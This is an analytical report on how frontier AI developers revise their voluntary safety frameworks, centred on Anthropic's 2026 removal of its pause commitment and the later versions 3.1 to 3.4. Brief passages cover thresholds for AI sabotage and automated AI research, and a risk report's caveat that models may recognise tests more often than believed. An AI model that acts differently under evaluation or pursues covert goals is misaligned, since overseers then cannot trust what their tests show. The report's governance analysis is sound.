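# When loosening an AI safety commitment is legitimate revision and when it is backsliding

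## What developer safety frameworks promise and how they are changed

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety framework sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from those models. The usual worries are help with chemical or biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of the promises in these frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Sometimes the new version requires less than the old one, and it is often hard to tell whether the company has corrected a mistake or gone back on its word. People who follow the field closely disagree about this, and the argument sharpened in February 2026, when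 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had been advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer should state which observed capabilities would make it unsafe to go on, which protections it needs to contain them, how it will test for early warnings, and whether it is prepared to pause if the protections lag. The paper also called for accountability, including some guarantee that changes to the policy would not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

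METR hoped the design would appeal to people who disagreed about how soon dangerous capabilities would arrive. People who think they are close would expect the policy to restrict developers soon, and people who think they are far off would expect it to require little beyond testing. METR did not think voluntary policies would be enough. It wanted developers to try the rules out so that regulators could later build on rules that had been tested.

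OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. By autumn 2024, sixteen companies had said they would write similar frameworks.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, it will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who helped METR develop the idea, works through one example at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The risk in his example is that a model could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

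The developer begins by testing the model, but nobody can run the most informative experiment, which would give determined novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. A developer can instead have volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless pathogen or, for far less money, give the model written questions on chemistry and biology. Because the questions are easier than the real task, a model that fails them is unlikely to be much of an adviser, but one that passes may still be harmless.

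The developer then compares the results with a threshold, the capability level that triggers the commitment. Karnofsky suggests setting it where a model could give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Because the tests are rough, a developer can build in a margin and act when a model seems to be nearing the threshold.

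Crossing the threshold triggers two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only with protections, such as refusal training or filters on requests and answers, that reliably stop even a determined user from getting weapons advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them, since anyone who has the weights can strip out the refusal training.

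The last part, the pause commitment, requires the developer to stop if the safeguards are not ready. What it must stop depends on which safeguard is missing. In METR's version of the example, a developer that cannot prevent misuse does not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. A developer that cannot secure the weights protects them as well as it can and trains no more models with that capability until its security improves.

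Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at higher levels. It based the scheme loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from 2023, describes the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company could not meet the level its models called for as the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail and deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models concerned. OpenAI's first framework rated models from low to critical. Under it, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated above medium after safeguards, or further develop one that rated above high. Google DeepMind listed "critical capability levels"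 but left the safeguards for each level to be decided case by case.

Real frameworks are much less precise than Karnofsky's example. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" around the most burdensome steps, including pausing, often with no indication of who makes the final decision. The scores measure what companies wrote down, and companies may do more or less than that.

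### Who can change a framework

A developer can change its own safety framework. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. Regulators and customers have no vote. Anthropic's log lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. Many of the changes in the log add requirements or leave them unchanged. In March 2025, for example, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust power to request outside review of its risk reports.

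Some jurisdictions have begun to regulate safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and explain any material changes to it. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires publication. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. According to Stelling and colleagues, the California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates a framework it wrote itself, though what would count as a violation is still unclear.

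A company may also keep separate documents for its legal duties and its voluntary commitments. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still describes the RSP as voluntary. A legal duty to publish a framework therefore doesn't by itself show which of a company's promises the law covers.

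### Five ways to loosen a commitment

Loosening is any change that makes a commitment demand less, whatever the reason for it. Renumbering the levels without altering what they require is not loosening. An if-then commitment has several working parts, and a developer can loosen it at any of them. Suppose an invented company has published this:

*If tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, we will install filters that hold out against expert attackers for 200 hours, and we will not release the model until the filters pass.*

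| Form of loosening | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | "Can guide a novice" becomes "can guide a novice through every step without a single error". |
| Weaken the safeguard | "200 hours" becomes "20 hours". |
| Remove the consequence | "We will not release the model until the filters pass" becomes "we will publish a report if the filters fail". |
| Narrow the scope | "A model" becomes "a model that we sell to the public", which leaves out models that only staff use. |
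| Move the matter to another document | The company deletes the clause and covers chemical weapons in its terms of use, which contain no test and no pause. |

The last form, relocation, leaves the commitment unchanged if the whole clause moves and the new document has the same force. It becomes loosening when something is left out, such as the test, the pause, or the board's role in approving changes.

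Edits to these frameworks can be very small. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in them, documents one edit to a sentence about safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a system is safe enough. The sentence originally promised that red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, "will" lead to updates of the safety case. In the later version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The study also found that a footnote to the second version of OpenAI's framework narrowed its scope. Under the footnote, models that OpenAI derives by distillation, fine-tuning or compression from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safeguards. OpenAI published a twelve-item list of changes with that version, but did not include the footnote.

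All five forms involve an edit, which outsiders can find by comparing versions. But a company can sometimes loosen a vague commitment without editing it. If it has promised to keep risk "acceptable" and never defined the word, it can accept more risk while the wording stays the same. This is one reason Stelling and colleagues want developers to state the probability and severity of harm they will tolerate, because outsiders can see a later retreat from a stated figure.

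### Loosening, recalibration and backsliding

In this report, "loosening" is a neutral term. A loosening is recalibration if better knowledge or changed facts justify it and the developer makes it in good faith. It is backsliding if the developer makes it because the commitment has become inconvenient, without a justification that addresses the commitment's purpose.

The text of a change does not show whether it is legitimate revision or backsliding. Suppose the company cuts the 200 hours in the invented clause to 20. Perhaps it has learned that every successful attack on its filters comes within the first ten hours, so the remaining 190 added nothing. Or perhaps its newest model failed at hour 30 and the launch is next month. The edited line is the same in both cases. The difference lies in what evidence the company had when it acted and whether the new rule still serves the old one's purpose.

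One fairly minor change to Anthropic's RSP could be read as either legitimate revision or backsliding. The first RSP called for capability evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six. Anthropic disclosed at the time that its latest evaluations had finished three days late. It said the delay had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. That reason is plausible, and volunteering the missed deadline is some evidence of good faith. But the company also doubled the interval after missing a deadline. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how much a model's capabilities can grow in six months and how much worse the rushed tests were.

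*Silent Revision* records whether a developer disclosed a change separately from whether the change weakened the framework. That seems right, because a company can openly announce a weaker commitment or fail to mention a sound technical correction. Disclosure still helps, because without a change log and stated reasons outsiders have almost no basis for judging a change.

### The two positions

One camp holds that developers wrote the early rules in ignorance and ought to correct them. When the first frameworks appeared, no models had the feared capabilities, and there was no record of incidents from which to estimate how often things go wrong. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, likens the early commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first release that a software company puts out to learn from its faults. Google DeepMind itself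 called its framework exploratory, OpenAI called its thresholds speculative, and Anthropic called its commitments a best guess. Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, so on this view the realistic alternative to a rough rule in 2023 was no rule at all. If every softening counts as a betrayal, companies also have good reason to promise very little. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky adds that people should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically, and not only in its details. He is married to Anthropic's president and led the company's 2026 rewrite, so he has a stake in the matter, but his argument can still be judged on its merits.

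The other camp holds that rules give outsiders no assurance if the company that wrote them can rewrite them at will. Assurance here means a reason to expect the company to keep a commitment even when doing so is against its interests. A promise to pause matters when a model is finished, a rival is about to launch and the safeguards are not ready, and a company that can amend the promise has a way out of keeping it. Outsiders must then judge the company's leaders, because they can't rely on the document to predict what the company will do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that what remains of Anthropic's commitments are statements of intent, and that one can either trust its leadership to decide well or not. People in this camp accept that rules need correcting. One critic in the LessWrong discussion grants that everyone expected Anthropic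 to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but objects that removing the if-then commitments altogether was a different kind of change. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, even thinks the original policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for having promised it.

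## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing both training and release of models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures required for them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before 3.0, Anthropic still said it would not train or release models that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that language.

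The old commitment did have an exception, which Anthropic widened over time, according to Williams and Freund's assessment of the rewrite on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers still took the pause to be binding.

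### What Anthropic took out

Besides the pause commitment, Anthropic removed much of what it had promised about future models. Earlier editions specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, and the new one covers only the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explains that it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for models that do not exist yet. It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of its systems.

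Anthropic also stopped promising stronger protection for model weights. The old RSP reserved an ASL-4 security standard for more capable models. Williams and Freund equate that standard with Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which would protect weights against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic now recommends that level of security to the whole industry.

Version 3.0 also dropped AI R&D-4, a threshold for AI that does AI research, and kept only a higher one. Under the old policy, a model would cross AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then owe an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explained how Anthropic had mitigated them. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its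 newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

So Anthropic removed a requirement when it was close to taking effect. That looks bad, but the company had already published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 because it didn't want to rely on its own judgement that the model fell short of the threshold. The report contained at least part of what an affirmative case would have, though Anthropic no longer had a duty to produce such a case.

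Anthropic also removed radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from the RSP and covers them in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead.

### What Anthropic kept and what it added

Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and it promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model weights.

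For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic set out its own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. The table gives shortened versions of both.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
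| Helping expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND Level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
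| Automating AI research enough to double the pace of progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test models for dangerous tendencies, and submit risk reports to outside review | Make a strong argument that covers top-tier states, dangerous goals in the models, and insiders up to the chief executive |

The plans in the middle column consist mostly of activities, while the recommendations describe a standard of safety. Anthropic could carry out every item in its plan for automated research and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. It acknowledges that it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

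Anthropic kept some promises to delay in an appendix. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, the company promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

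Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

To make up for what it removed, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on them and says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

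The other is a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must assess the overall risk in the report and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal risk (what it adds to the risk from other developers' models) is small. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

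Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had redacted so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. A highly capable model was one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The company's officers, its board or the Trust would decide whether the redactions were that extensive. The rules for the review itself are stricter. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they may publish criticism of the company if they leave out confidential details.

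### The reasons Anthropic gave

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it first described what had worked. It said that the RSP had pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests, and that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards into operation in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It then gave three reasons for restructuring the policy.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence about capabilities turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

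Anthropic also wrote that governments had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level in the United States.

Finally, Anthropic thought one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Its example was RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from the national security community. Anthropic had not defined its own higher levels. It considered defining them in a way it could easily meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

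In the policy, Anthropic put more weight on a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

### Early reactions

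News coverage focused on the pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge, and quoted a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, used the same image in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it was easy to get the impression the company had bound itself, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". He had been pushing for the change for about a year, partly because he felt some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work.

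Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a public promise to pause would face scrutiny and perhaps regulatory intervention, but a company that admits high risk in a Risk Report and defends the release anyway will not provoke the same reaction. An actual pause would also have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. They worry less about the loss than others do because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

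They defend the rewrite by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when its safeguards were not ready, but it would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the competitor clause to go ahead anyway, but this would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The third option was to drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures. They prefer the third because the company is then honest about what it will do.

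The comparison is a persuasive argument against keeping a promise that nobody at the company means to honour, but it is a weaker defence of the text Anthropic adopted, because Anthropic had more than three options. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that the company could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have done either without pausing unilaterally. They also object that the company still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact.

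Others accused Anthropic of breaking its commitments, and some concluded that its new promises deserve less trust. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. If so, it withdrew a promise before it applied and did not release a model in violation of it. Withdrawing the promise may still have wronged the people who relied on it.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even in cases its appendix does not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The sentence corrects a misreading of version 3.0 as ruling out a voluntary pause, but it does not restore the old commitment, because Anthropic could strongly consider pausing and still decide not to.

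Later that month, version 3.2 made outside review less dependent on the two conditions described above. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now ask for a review at any time, and the company needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under Version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses it if it can replace scarce experts, allowing a well-resourced team to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The damage now has to be only comparable to COVID-19 or worse. This lowers the threshold, but requiring the model to replace an expert raises it, because that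 is harder than giving significant help. Anthropic said the new wording tracks the threat better. Whether the change is a loosening overall is unclear from the text alone.

The July edition, version 3.4, narrowed access to the full Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted versions to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted versions for the rest. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Those are ordinary reasons for a large company, but the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer people can now do so. In the same edition, Anthropic promised to disclose, at a high level, when it redacts a public report.

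Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated AI research, which decides when a model counts as highly capable. A developer can meet it in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation of research is a plausible main cause.

Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic says the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasons that such a trend might continue without speeding up, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.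 AI could therefore do much of the research without triggering the compulsory outside reviews or the surviving promises to delay, which depend on this threshold.

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as the current one.

### How the new measures have worked

Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. By April it had launched its ambitious security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed a goal, due on 1 January 2027, of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It built an automated system and compared the results with those of bounties it had run between April and September. A dated goal with a stated comparison is easier to check than most promises in safety frameworks, though Anthropic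 judged the result itself. It has also added a goal of developing policy proposals on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. One of its supporting claims was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also listed ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company's Risk Reports have had some outside scrutiny.

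Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. METR's doubts still matter because the reports are supposed to show when the risk is no longer low.

METR could question the argument because Anthropic had written it down, which is a point in favour of Risk Reports. But Anthropic redacted the public version, so ordinary readers can check only part of the argument.

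### The dispute in the autumn

On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that the company had shared with Congress. Calvin argued that Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings, citing nine items that Mowshowitz lists. One was version 3 of the RSP, which Calvin described as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Another was the separate compliance framework, which he said has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Others included Anthropic's spending on speeding up AI research and its purchases of computing power.

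Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Until then it gave access only to a few cyber defence partners. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He conceded that the company could have handled some matters better, including the draft bill. According to Mowshowitz, he defended the RSP changes as necessary for flexibility.

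The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold a model back when no rule requires it. It is less useful as a defence of version 3.0, because Anthropic delayed over cyberattacks, a risk that the new RSP does not list, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company no choice.

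Overall, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he thinks that culture is still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic could succeed if careful operation and concern for safety are enough to solve the problems, but if the problems are much harder than that, he considers the outlook grim for everyone.

### A pause outside the policy

Amodei had meanwhile begun to argue, in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees', and the company has since begun working with them.

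On 30 November, Amodei went further and announced a pause on releases in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep pace with development. In the essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

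Nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic was pausing general releases. Supporters of the rewrite can cite this as restraint without a rule, but the 2023 commitment also covered training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes several of the legislative proposals but still considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Version 3.4 sets no condition that Anthropic must meet before it ends the pause.

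## How much a commitment binds when its maker can revise it

Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment because it had always been free to amend the policy that contained it. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka argues that Anthropic therefore never made a commitment, because a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. In his view, the 2023 policy left out the condition that mattered most: whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came. He compares the policy to a website's promise never to share its users' private messages, when the owner can change the privacy policy at any time. A week later the owner changes it and sends the messages to strangers.

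Habryka also objected to how Anthropic's staff had talked about the policy. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only been defending the clarity of the text and had not claimed that the company would never rewrite it. Habryka thinks Anthropic should have described the policy as an internal document published for transparency. The company could then have promised only to announce changes and to put them before its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

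Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that "revise anytime" is not remotely accurate, because this change took a year and was "a very long and effortful process". He wants revisions to meet some resistance, but rather less than this one did.

Habryka is talking about what the rules allowed, and Karnofsky about how hard the change was in practice. The rules set no minimum period, so Anthropic could have moved faster if its leaders had agreed sooner. It made its next four revisions in just over three months, and at least one of them loosened a promise. Slowness still has some value, because a company that needs a year to get out of a promise cannot do it in the week before a launch.

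### When a company keeps a promise it could change

A company that considers only its own interests will keep a commitment if, when it comes due, revising it would harm the company more than keeping it. Keeping it could reduce the company's sales or weaken its position against rivals. The assurance outsiders get is therefore the probability that revising the commitment will be the more harmful choice for the company.

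Suppose a company has promised to delay a launch, and revising that promise would cost it $300 million. If the delay would cost nothing, the company would wait even without the promise. If the delay would cost $100 million, the company would prefer to launch, but it waits because revising would cost more. In this case the promise changes what the company does, even though the company is free to revise it. If the delay would cost $2 billion, the company revises the promise and launches.

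A revisable commitment therefore gives some assurance, but none in the $2 billion case, which may be the case people wanted the promise for. A pause costs the most when the finished model is very capable and a rival is close behind, and the same capability can make the model dangerous. If delays cost $100 million on nine occasions out of ten and $2 billion on the tenth, the company will keep its word on the first nine, and outsiders can infer very little from that record about what it will do on the tenth.

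Leaders who care about safety will count the harm they avoid, which makes K smaller. Outsiders can take some comfort from that, but they are then relying on the leaders' values more than on the promise.

An outsider can sometimes estimate K and R well enough to make a prediction. Habryka says he repeatedly told people that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security commitments before it had to meet them. He thought a company working at Anthropic's pace couldn't protect its model weights from state-backed hackers, so keeping the promise would wreck it. He says Anthropic's employees dismissed this. He was right about the outcome, but a single successful prediction, recalled afterwards by the person who made it, is modest evidence.

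Economists have also modelled promises that are kept only with some probability. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) model a central bank that announces the best plan it can, later has an incentive to abandon it, and does so with a fixed probability that the public knows. They call this quasi commitment and use the probability to measure how much credibility the bank lacks. If the probability is 10 percent each quarter, for example, the plan has a 43 percent chance of lasting two years. A fixed probability does not suit a pause commitment, because a company is much more likely to abandon one in some quarters than in others.

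A company may also have easier ways to avoid a commitment than revising it, such as deciding that it does not yet apply. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and that he felt enormous pressure to find that its models fell short. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he was glad to remove the pressure.

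A company can also escape a commitment by not keeping it and hoping that nobody notices. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The promises carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to monitor them. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent on the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. These figures understate what companies did, because a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it also scored zero. That is itself a problem, because outsiders could not tell such a company from one that had broken its promise. R is therefore the difficulty of the easiest way out, and making formal revision harder gives little extra assurance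 if a company can reinterpret the promise or quietly ignore it.

### What makes revision costly

Several things can make a company hesitate before it weakens a commitment:

- Embarrassment. The company has to admit that it will not meet a standard it once associated with safety. Karnofsky's original hope for these policies rested largely on this. He has also seen colleagues hesitate to change a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next public report.
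- Staff. Employees who joined partly because of the promise may object or leave. This matters most if they are hard to replace.
- Regulators. An obvious retreat may encourage legislators to write stricter laws. The explanation that California's SB 53 requires is a smaller cost, because the developer doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is good.
- Customers. Some may have chosen a supplier for its caution. But customers also want the new model, so this is probably the weakest of the five.
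- Procedure. Getting a board's approval takes time, and it gives people who had no part in drafting the change a chance to object. The cost is higher if those people do not depend on the executives who want it.

Apart from procedure, these costs depend on how other people react, so they shrink if people stop minding. If everyone already expects a company to drop its pause commitment, the company loses little by dropping it, and the expectation helps to bring about the result. This is why the dispute over the word "commitment" has practical consequences. Habryka says that Anthropic's employees told him he should hold the company to its thresholds. By saying so, they made the policy more expensive to revise. When the company later explains that the policy was always open to change, it makes the next revision cheaper. (Whether it wronged the people who believed it is a separate, moral question.)

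If critics penalise revision more heavily, companies will keep more of their promises but will probably make fewer. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies what governments would lose by reneging as a key reason they avoid strong commitments on exchange rates. Karnofsky says much the same about safety frameworks: he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 had he known that people would treat loosening as dishonourable.

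### Rules and discretion in economics

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly in connection with central banks. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) started this work by showing that a government can make the best available decision at every moment and still get a worse result than if it had followed a fixed rule.

One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth building levees to protect them. The government announces that it will build no levees, but people expect it to change its mind once there are houses to protect. They build, and the government then builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once a product has been invented, the public would gain from letting everyone copy it, but people would invent less if the government always allowed copying.

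The mathematical version has two periods. What people do in the first, x₁, depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, π₂. By the second period x₁ is fixed, so the government chooses the π₂ that is best given x₁. A government that could bind itself in advance would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁. The two choices are the same only if expectations of π₂ do not affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ do not affect welfare. Otherwise the government will later want to abandon the plan that was best at the start, which economists call time inconsistency. The Nobel Prize (2004) committee called this the paper's key insight when it honoured the two economists.

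Their main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. If people expect 2 percent inflation and the government produces 4, unemployment falls to 4 percent. But people learn to expect 4 percent inflation, and unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays high. A government that could not create surprises would have the same unemployment with stable prices.

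A pause commitment can work the same way. If staff believe the company will really stop when the safeguards are late, they have a strong reason to finish them early. But if the safeguards are late anyway, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out only costs money. Staff who foresee that the company won't pause feel less pressure from the start. Karnofsky doubts that this was important at Anthropic. He thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly adopted a goal, and he expects the new Roadmap, which has no threat of a pause behind it, to work about as well or better.

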